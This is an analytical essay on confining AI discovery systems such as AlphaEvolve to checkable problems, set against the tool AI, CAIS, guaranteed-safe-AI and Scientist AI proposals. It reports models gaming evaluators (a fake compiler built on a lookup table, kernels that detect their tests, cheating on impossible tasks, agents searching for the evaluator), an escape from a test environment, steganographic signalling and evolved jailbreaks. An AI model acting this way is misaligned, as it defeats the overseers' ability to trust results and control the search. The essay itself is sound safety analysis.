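For the cap set, *W* is practically zero. A hostile proposer could probably do no worse than hide a message in its choice of set. About 10³⁴ rearrangements of the points in the eight-dimensional space keep every line a line, and each turns a valid set into another valid set. Choosing among the resulting sets could encode at most about 14 characters. People could erase the message by applying one of these rearrangements at random.

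For the ranking, *W* is larger but limited, since engineers could restore the old rule once they noticed the wasted capacity. The rule's inputs also limit *W*. In the code published by Novikov and colleagues, the rule receives only four numbers: the processors and memory the job needs, and the processors and memory the machine has free. It doesn't receive the job owner's name, so it can't easily single out one customer. It could still detect a job that asks for an unusual amount of memory, much as one GPU kernel detected the size of its test inputs.

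For the kernel, the tests set hardly any limit on *W*. Hidden random tests limit how often a kernel is wrong, but not how bad its errors are. A kernel that is wrong on a fraction *ε* of inputs passes all *n* independent random tests with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With 1,000 tests, a kernel that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about a 0.004% chance of passing. One that is wrong on a millionth of inputs passes 99.9% of the time, and those inputs could be the ones that matter most. A proof that the output is correct for all inputs, as for Google's attention code, removes this danger but doesn't by itself rule out other effects, such as leaking secrets through running time.

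Nearly all software might fail this standard, but companies have reasons besides tests to trust programs that people write. Programmers usually know what the software is for, and few want to sabotage it. Confinement is supposed to work without any such trust in the proposer, so it needs a low *W*. If people have good evidence that a model is honest and competent, they can reasonably accept a higher *W*, but then the evaluator is no longer their only protection.

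People can lower *W* without a better score by letting the model change less of the program, giving the program fewer inputs, or using its output only where mistakes are easy to reverse. Cheng and colleagues observed that exploits were more frequent and subtler when a model could rewrite whole files than when it made limited edits.

### Whether stronger search finds more exploits

Suppose each candidate has a probability *p* of exploiting a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that a search of *N* candidates finds the flaw is then

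1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is one in 100,000, a search of 1,000 candidates has a 1% chance, and a search of 300,000 has a 95% chance. If the evaluator is exact and has no bugs, no false result can pass, so *p* and the chance are both zero however long the search runs. In real searches candidates are not independent, and one that partly exploits a flaw can lead to others that exploit it fully. The formula may therefore underestimate the risk of a long search.

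A better model could raise or lower *p*, because it may find flaws that a weaker one would miss but may also find legitimate solutions that a weaker one could not. Experiments so far have given mixed results.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write short programs repeatedly until one passed a small set of tests, then used a much larger set to check whether that program was correct. Among the programs that passed the small set, those from weaker models were wrong more often. The share of wrong programs among passing programs also rose with the number of attempts allowed, even though the model learned nothing from one attempt to the next. This happened because models solve easy problems within a few attempts, so programs that pass only after many attempts are mostly for hard problems, on which wrong programs are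 more common.

This affects how long a search should run. If using a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, a program that passes is worth using only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. At that ratio, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computation is free. Most of the wrong programs contained ordinary bugs, such as failing on an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues note that a proof checker avoids this problem because it accepts no wrong proofs.

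*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to a test of search length. It gave AI agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature but not a second set that tested the features in combination. The experiment measured the gap between the pass rates on the two sets at each step of the search, with several models and three search strategies.

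The gap did not disappear with more steps, and in several settings the 90th-percentile gap grew. Weaker models had larger gaps, even though nearly all models passed almost all the visible tests.

A search can discard a genuine attempt at a task in favor of a program that exploits the tests. In one run, the task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. An early candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search instead selected a later candidate that compiled nothing. This candidate had a table of the right outputs for the visible test programs, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

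Zhao and colleagues overstate how much exploitation they found by calling the whole gap "reward hacking". They report that deliberate exploits like the table were rare, and that most of the gap came from features that worked separately but not together. A model that failed without trying to exploit the tests would produce the same gap. When the researchers made some combined tests visible, the gap for a database fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, but wider visible tests increased the gap for the compiler by 25 points.

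Evolutionary systems also overfit their scores. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs and checked the programming-competition results on private tests. Two of the four systems overfit the public score on at least 30% of the problems checked. On one problem, OpenEvolve's private result improved by 1,606 rating points, while ShinkaEvolve's fell by 1,610 although its public score had risen. With only 30 pairs of runs and problems, this is weak evidence about which system is better. Each run had 100 steps, so the experiment also provides little evidence about longer searches.

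More capable models generally cheated more on *ImpossibleBench* (2025), according to the US standards agency NIST. The benchmark changes the tests to conflict with the task, so a program can pass only by violating the instructions. But the cheating rates depend heavily on the tools around the model. *EvilGenie* (2025) notes that with a full set of tools, the rate was around 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.

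The two findings are compatible if better models need exploits less often on solvable tasks but are better at finding them when honest work fails. Studies of task difficulty fit this explanation. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more as puzzles got harder, for example when a word game allowed fewer guesses. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight recent models on 20 programming tasks and found that more models tended to try cheating on the harder ones. Thaman also found higher cheating rates on harder tasks, even among models that almost never cheated on the standard ones.

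This is a bad sign for discovery systems, because people deliberately use them on hard problems. If the best known solution is already optimal, even a stronger search can at best match it, and any higher score must come from an exploit or an error in the evaluator.

Training may matter as well as ability. Thaman compared two models built on the same base and found exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose further training relied on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, because the two models differed in all of their later training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 0%, and *Coding or Cheating?* found that earlier reports of cheating by Claude models no longer applied to recent ones. Greater ability therefore does not always lead to a higher exploit rate.

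Few experiments address this question, and none varied both the strength of the model and the length of the search in a system like AlphaEvolve while counting exploits. Georgiev and colleagues compared cheap and expensive models, and searches with 2 to 20 parallel threads, but measured only how quickly the searches found good results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, declines to infer a general effect of scale from differences between models. The view that confinement weakens as search gets stronger therefore rests mostly on the arithmetic above, along with cases such as the transaction scheduler, where only two of 40 runs found the extreme exploit.

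Adding checks to the search doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* suggests auditing for exploits during the search, so that the evaluator improves along the way. But *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a study of agents that search for strategies, warns that the search can optimize against any correction made inside the loop. People can still audit during the search if they also keep a held-out test for the final result.

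### Harmful goals with working evaluators

Even a perfect evaluator protects only against outputs that differ from what its user asked for. If the user wants something harmful, a better evaluator makes the search more dangerous.

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues demonstrated this with a drug-design program. The program normally penalized molecules it predicted to be toxic, but the researchers changed it to reward them instead. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the program generated 40,000 candidates within hours. The researchers made none of the molecules and published the result as a warning.

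The experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a search, as the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, but it didn't show that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted. The evaluator was a statistical model, and a search for harmful molecules can exploit its errors just as a search for useful ones can. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, considers the danger overstated, partly because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. This is a fair point about new molecules, but it doesn't apply to every harmful goal, and some goals have much more reliable evaluators. For instance, a program can test directly whether an attack on software works. Kramár and colleagues evolved jailbreaks to test their own detectors, but an attacker could use the same score to evolve jailbreaks for real use.

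One way to limit misuse is to restrict which evaluators people may run. Urbina and colleagues recommended offering drug-discovery models through an online service, so that the provider can control their use, and creating a hotline for reporting misuse. A provider of discovery systems could similarly refuse certain goals. Refusing them would be harder with AlphaEvolve's cloud version, because Google receives only the scores from a customer's evaluator. Google could still examine the problem description and the candidate programs, but a customer could describe the goal misleadingly. Customers could also switch to an open-source system with a model that runs on their own computers.

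Another option is to restrict the data from which people build harmful evaluators. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) reports that leaving out the sensitive examples is not enough, because a model can extrapolate to them from the rest. The researchers instead added random errors to the sensitive part of the data, which made predictions there less accurate. Their test with real molecules used a harmless property, how readily a substance dissolves in fat, so it is still uncertain whether the method would work for toxicity.

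Such restrictions create a problem for chemists, who need accurate predictions of toxicity to avoid making dangerous substances by accident. Campbell and colleagues aim to hinder individuals and small groups, and acknowledge that a state could collect its own data. Someone who has designed a harmful molecule would still have to obtain materials, make the substance and find a way to use it. An imperfect restriction on evaluators can therefore be useful, provided that these later steps remain difficult.

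### Faster development of general AI

A search can also have harmful side effects even when its goal is legitimate and its output is correct. People might confine a powerful search to narrow problems because they consider more general AI systems dangerous. But AlphaEvolve has already helped to build such systems by shortening Gemini's training, speeding up attention code and improving the design of AI chips. The evaluators worked as intended, since Google wanted faster training.

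The direct gain in 2025 was small, but the expert time saved may matter more. Novikov and colleagues write that optimizing the matrix multiplication kernel took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering, which freed the engineers for other work. If stronger systems do the same for many parts of AI development, progress could speed up considerably, even though every output passes an exact check.

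There are two replies to this concern, though neither shows that the net effect is safe. The first is that many of these improvements would happen anyway, since engineers and ordinary optimization tools also look for faster code. The chip circuit supports this, because other tools found the same improvement. The second is that faster computing also helps people who work on safety, for instance by letting them train and test more detectors of misuse. But even if the improvements would come eventually, getting them sooner leaves less time to prepare, and nothing ensures that safety work will speed up as much as the rest.

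A stricter policy would exclude evaluators that measure the speed of AI training or the quality of AI chips. A company could apply this to its own searches fairly easily, because it knows what each program is for. But it would have to give up some of its most profitable uses of the system, and competitors might not do the same. The boundary is also hard to draw for general tools. A faster method of multiplying matrices can speed up graphics and scientific simulations as well as AI, and once someone publishes it, a rule about evaluators no longer controls how people use it.

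## Proposals to keep superhuman AI to checkable problems

Proposals to limit powerful AI to bounded or provable tasks are older than FunSearch. They differ mainly in whether they limit what an AI does with its results, how it is trained, or how general it is, or instead require someone to prove something about it. Discovery systems fit some of these proposals closely, and their record since 2023 is useful evidence on whether such limits would work and what their drawbacks would be.

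### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the institute, a charity that wanted to design a superhuman AI with provably good goals. He argued that it had overlooked a safer design he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

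Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows a person the action, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well. Programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky expected that they could do so in a general AI too.

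AlphaEvolve follows the tool version almost literally. *P* is the evaluator's score, *A* is the best candidate, and people decide whether to use it. But the search has to run candidates to score them, so it has some effects before anyone reviews the result. Karnofsky also expected a tool to explain itself openly, because a program without wants has no reason to trick its users. The puzzle with three guards weakens that assumption, since AlphaEvolve had only a score to maximize and its programs still sent the guards false messages. This matters less with an exact evaluator, because people can check a cap set without reading an explanation.

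Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, which treats the proposal as a kind of "planning Oracle" that does not modify itself. *Tools want to become agents* gives a reason to worry about such planners. If someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they control, the tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. This argument does not apply to a list of 512 points, which cannot contain such advice, but it does apply to open-ended plans and to programs that direct AI models, like the teams of software-writing agents that Cheng and colleagues evolved.

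### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, with no need for a single general agent. In one of his examples, a translation system might benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but each job has a definite input, output and end. If developers optimize the system for quality and efficiency, it will use its knowledge only to translate. Drexler concluded that general agents would offer little that services could not, as long as those services included developing new ones.

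FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are services in this sense. Drexler anticipated how they would depend on people, writing that automated discovery "requires human definition of search spaces" and would continue to for some time. But his services do not need a formal specification. Translation, for example, has no exact score. His model therefore covers much more work than confinement does, but with weaker evidence that any particular output is right.

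Drexler also argues that strong optimization constrains a system by focusing it on its task. The searches in earlier sections support this only where the score matched the task. Where the two differed, optimization led the search to exploit the difference, as with the scheduler that dropped 99 of every 100 transactions.

Drexler is more relaxed than many others about AI that speeds up AI research. He thinks basic research, such as finding better training methods, can be fast and safe with little human guidance, but that the products built from it need careful control. By that standard, using AlphaEvolve to shorten Gemini's training is acceptable. But he also lists the risk that AI services could make dangerous general agents easier to build.

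*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, called his ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. More than four years after Drexler's report, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* pointed out that it had neglected foundation models, which companies train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had given the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. AlphaEvolve combines the two approaches by using a general model to provide a narrow service. Only the evaluator and the permitted outputs are narrow, and Google can use the same model for other tasks.

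Drexler still expects specialization to be an advantage. According to *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide from January 2026, his recent work envisions coordinated small models that outcompete large ones on narrow tasks, which could make superintelligence both nearer and safer. Discovery systems give this forecast little support so far. FunSearch did well with a small model, but AlphaEvolve did worse when its developers restricted it to a small one.

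That same month, Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credited Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of improving services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. That forecast fits the years up to 2025 better than it fits July 2026, when agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components:

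- A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, with a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or a comparable assurance.

Some discovery systems already have versions of all three:

| Output | World model | Specification | Verifier |
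|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set | None needed | No three points lie on a line | A check of every pair of points |
| Fusion circuit | Equations for the particles and qubits | The output is within 0.01 of the correct state | Lean |
| Borg's ranking rule | A simulator of data centers | Less stranded capacity | Test runs, with no proof |

The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and it should overestimate those effects where it cannot be exact. The evaluator for the moving sofa overestimated on a small scale when it discarded any part of the shape that might have touched a wall between two checks. But the model need not describe the whole world. The fusion circuit, for example, required no model of the laboratory or the people in it.

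But a guarantee about a circuit does not cover the AI that designed it. Lean confirmed that Google's circuits were correct, but nobody proved that the agents would leave other computers alone while they worked. Discovery systems can therefore supply verified parts for the program that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, but a full guarantee would also have to cover the search that produces them.

An AI that acts in the open world would probably need a world model learned from data. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to make such a model safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or feedback, and they can persist when the model is updated. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic version that a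 verifier can analyze. The paper is a research agenda, but it cites early results on measuring how much such abstractions differ from what they represent.

A short calculation shows why that measurement matters. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm in the model to *δ*, and the model's predictions differ from reality with probability at most *ε* at each step. Over *T* steps,

real chance of harm ≤ *δ* + *Tε*

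If *δ* is one in a million, *ε* is one in 100,000 and the AI takes 10,000 steps, the limit is about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from errors in the world model, so a stronger proof would hardly lower it. Cap set problems avoid such errors because they concern only the points themselves and need no world model.

### Scientist AI and Aguirre's tools

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes building a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. To keep goals from emerging, its developers would train it on an objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world. They might also restrict it to counterfactual questions, such as what would be true if nobody ever read the answer. The AI would then have no reason to choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

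Discovery systems fit this proposal only in part. The score of a cap set comes from computation alone, as Bengio and colleagues would want, but the search selects whatever scores highest, while a Scientist AI should favor what is probably true. A Scientist AI would also answer questions that no evaluator covers, which makes it more widely useful, but people would have to rely on how its developers trained it. The two might work well together, for example if a Scientist AI estimated how likely it is that a high-scoring GPU kernel is an exploit.

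One use that Bengio and colleagues have in mind is helping people build even smarter AI more safely. They consider this task particularly dangerous to give to agents. AlphaEvolve already does a small part of it, since it shortened Gemini's training.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; last revised March 2025) proposes preventing companies from building AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls the remaining systems tool AI in the chapter *Engineering the future*. The least risky have only one of the three features, like AlphaGo, which is superhuman at Go and does nothing else. Systems with two need careful management. Where a tool acts on its own, Aguirre asks for a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and "a reason to believe that number". He hopes AI will help people prove such guarantees for much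 more complex programs than they can now.

FunSearch would easily qualify as a tool, since its model was small and could only return a function. AlphaEvolve is harder to classify because Gemini is general and capable, and only its role in the loop limits its autonomy. Aguirre accepts combined systems with opaque parts, but only if no part comes close to general AI. Confinement would allow ever stronger proposers as long as they could not fool the evaluator or escape the sandbox, whereas Aguirre's proposal would at some point require companies to stop building stronger ones.

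Aguirre made the case again on May 11, 2026, in the Future of Life Institute interview *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. The institute's notes on the interview list liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. These are mostly legal and political measures, and he needs them because companies compete.

### Whether tools lose to agents

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will favor agents, partly for economic reasons. If a person has to approve every action and the approvals take up half of a process's time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process, so companies will want to remove the person. Drexler replies that this pressure is strong for tactical decisions, such as those on a battlefield, but weak for strategic ones, where speed matters less, mistakes are more serious and people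 can evaluate the AI's advice.

Another reply is that automatic evaluators take people out of the repeated part of the work. AlphaEvolve can test thousands of candidates without waiting for approval, but someone still has to write the evaluator and review the winning candidate. Suppose the evaluator takes 10 days to write and the search used to take engineers 90 days. An instant search would shorten the project from 100 days to 10, and after that only writing the evaluator faster would help. Some of the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* needed months to work out what their evaluators should reward, so companies will be tempted to let AI write evaluators too. Nagda and colleagues let AI write their fast gadget checker, but they kept the slow original for the final check.

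Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can always act as a tool by only communicating, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. AgenticEvolve's agents found better packing rules when they could run experiments, which supports this argument.

But those experiments were simulations on the agents' own data, so better results did not require power over the outside world. Gwern's comparison is also about performance, not safety. An agent that can run experiments can use them to look for the evaluator, as a few of AgenticEvolve's agents did.

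Gwern's forecast has held up well. In three years, Google went from a model that returned one function to teams of agents that share notes and write proofs. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this trend to companies building the agents their customers want, and adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent anyway. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a broken test.

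Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, who worked on AlphaEvolve, takes a different view. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), he writes that such systems "remain a tool in the hands of scientists". Scientists do choose the problems and use the results, but that does not settle how a system behaves during the search, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about.

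In 2012, Karnofsky considered that people might build agents to gain power. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do that would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so the remedy is security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This answer is reasonable, but it means that tool AI cannot succeed by design alone. It also has to be enforced, which is why Aguirre's list of laws and agreements matters.

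### Work that has no evaluator

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator. In the natural sciences, only some experiments can be simulated or automated, and they left out tasks that require manual ones. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) makes the same point about the method in general. A reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for accepting a result, but requiring one restricts science to the fields that have one, such as algorithms, proofs and code.

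Novikov and colleagues expect the range of checkable problems to widen as discoveries accumulate and more people recognize the value of setting up problems with robust evaluators. Two applications that Google DeepMind reported in May 2026 show some progress. AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that plans the flow of power through electricity grids, raising the share of cases with a feasible solution from 14% to over 88%. It also helped raise the accuracy of natural disaster risk predictions by 5%, averaged over 20 categories such as wildfires and floods.

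A program can check whether a power flow is feasible by testing it against known equations and limits. It can check disaster predictions only against recorded events, so their score is a statistical estimate, like the misuse detectors' scores. Neither application required a new experiment. If these applications are typical, evaluators are spreading mainly to fields that already have equations or good records.

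Medicine is much harder to cover. Finding out whether a drug helps patients takes trials that can last years, and a search can exploit the errors in a model that predicts their outcome. A laboratory experiment could serve as the evaluator, but people would then have to make each substance before they knew whether it was safe.

Aguirre admits that doing without general AI would delay cures and calls this "a real cost". He argues that good tools would still speed up existing researchers' work, and that people can wait for the remaining benefits until someone can build general AI safely. Strictly confining superhuman AI to checkable problems would delay cures more than Aguirre's proposal, because it would also exclude tools that suggest promising drugs without a reliable score.

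People can extend the range of problems these systems can work on by accepting weaker evaluators. Novikov and colleagues let a language model grade qualities that are hard to define, such as the simplicity of a program, and Google Cloud suggests fitting a statistical model to experts' preferences. Both methods are easier to exploit than an exact check, so the number of problems with an evaluator could grow much faster than the number with a trustworthy one.

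### Whether a specification is as hard as alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want. Writing an evaluator might be just as hard if it has to state exactly what people want. Karnofsky raised a similar objection to the Singularity Institute's plan. He quoted Wei Dai, a computer engineer, who feared that someone would prove a design safe and then discover a mistake in the proof or in the formal definition of "safety". Such mistakes still occurred in cryptography after decades of research. Karnofsky added that a definition could express its designers' values correctly and still lead to a catastrophe they had not foreseen. He put the chance of a bad outcome above 90%, though he acknowledged having no tight argument for this.

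The objection is much weaker for a cap set, whose specification takes one sentence and involves no human values. Optimizing existing software is also fairly easy to specify, because the new version, as with Google's attention code, only has to compute the same results as the old one. Drexler argues that people can also automate biomedical research without defining human welfare.

People can also learn from errors in a narrow specification. When Google's agents exploited the way a specification counted gates, the researchers revised it and searched again. Karnofsky's main fear was a plan with no such feedback, in which people release an all-powerful AI based on an untested theory. A series of contained searches avoids that, as long as no single output can do irreversible damage.

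The objection is strongest against guaranteed safe AI in the open world. If an AI runs a city's power grid, it is easy to write a rule that it must never exceed the capacity of a line, but a rule that it must never cause serious harm has to define harm, and perhaps weigh a blackout in one district against a risk of fire in another. Proving a simpler property, such as that a person can always shut the AI down, avoids these questions but guarantees much less.

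### The Riemann hypothesis and the price of restriction

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose AI. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

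The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second, day and night. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

This is strong evidence for checking outputs. To accept the proof, people only had to confirm that the checker was sound and that the formal statement expressed the hypothesis, whose meaning mathematicians had agreed on for more than a century. They didn't have to trust Claude or read the whole proof. Lean can also check results that FunSearch's kind of evaluator cannot, such as OpenAI's lower bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication.

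Lean does not measure how much a proof explains. A 76,000-line version of one proof appeared on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean accepts both versions, but mathematicians will probably learn much more from the one that is over 200 times shorter.

The result weakens the case for narrow systems, because Claude is a general model that people also use for writing, programming and advice. A similar success came earlier in November, when the startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* by The Quantum Insider (November 2026).

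These cases do not show that generality was necessary, because no one has compared the general models with a specialized prover given the same resources. Specialized systems had also made progress. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* notes that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But a ban on general models in 2024 would probably have delayed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps by many years.

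The price of a restriction therefore depends on where it falls. None of the proposals discusses this case, but they seem to imply the following:

| Proposal | What it limits | A general model searching for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Acting on results | Allowed |
| AI services | The scope and resources of each task | Allowed, as a bounded task |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Effects without a guarantee | Allowed if a guarantee also covers the search |
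| Scientist AI | Goals and agency | Not allowed if the model is an agent |
| Aguirre's tool AI | Autonomy, generality and capability combined | Probably not allowed |
| Confinement | Unchecked outputs and other effects | Allowed in a sandbox |

Aguirre's entry is uncertain because he judged tools manageable as long as they stayed about as powerful as the best systems available when he wrote, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger.

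Confining general models such as Claude to problems with an evaluator would weaken the incentive to build them. Companies spend enormous sums on these models partly because customers pay for work that no program can check, such as advice and writing. Without that revenue, companies might not have built a model strong enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Once such a model exists, its owner has a strong incentive to use it for everything else. The Lean certificate also covers only the proof, so it is no evidence that the model was safe while it searched.

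Aguirre could reply that mathematicians had already waited 167 years for this proof and could have waited longer. Most pure mathematics can wait, because a delay harms almost nobody. That argument is much harder to make to patients who need a new drug, and drug research is also where reliable evaluators are scarcest.
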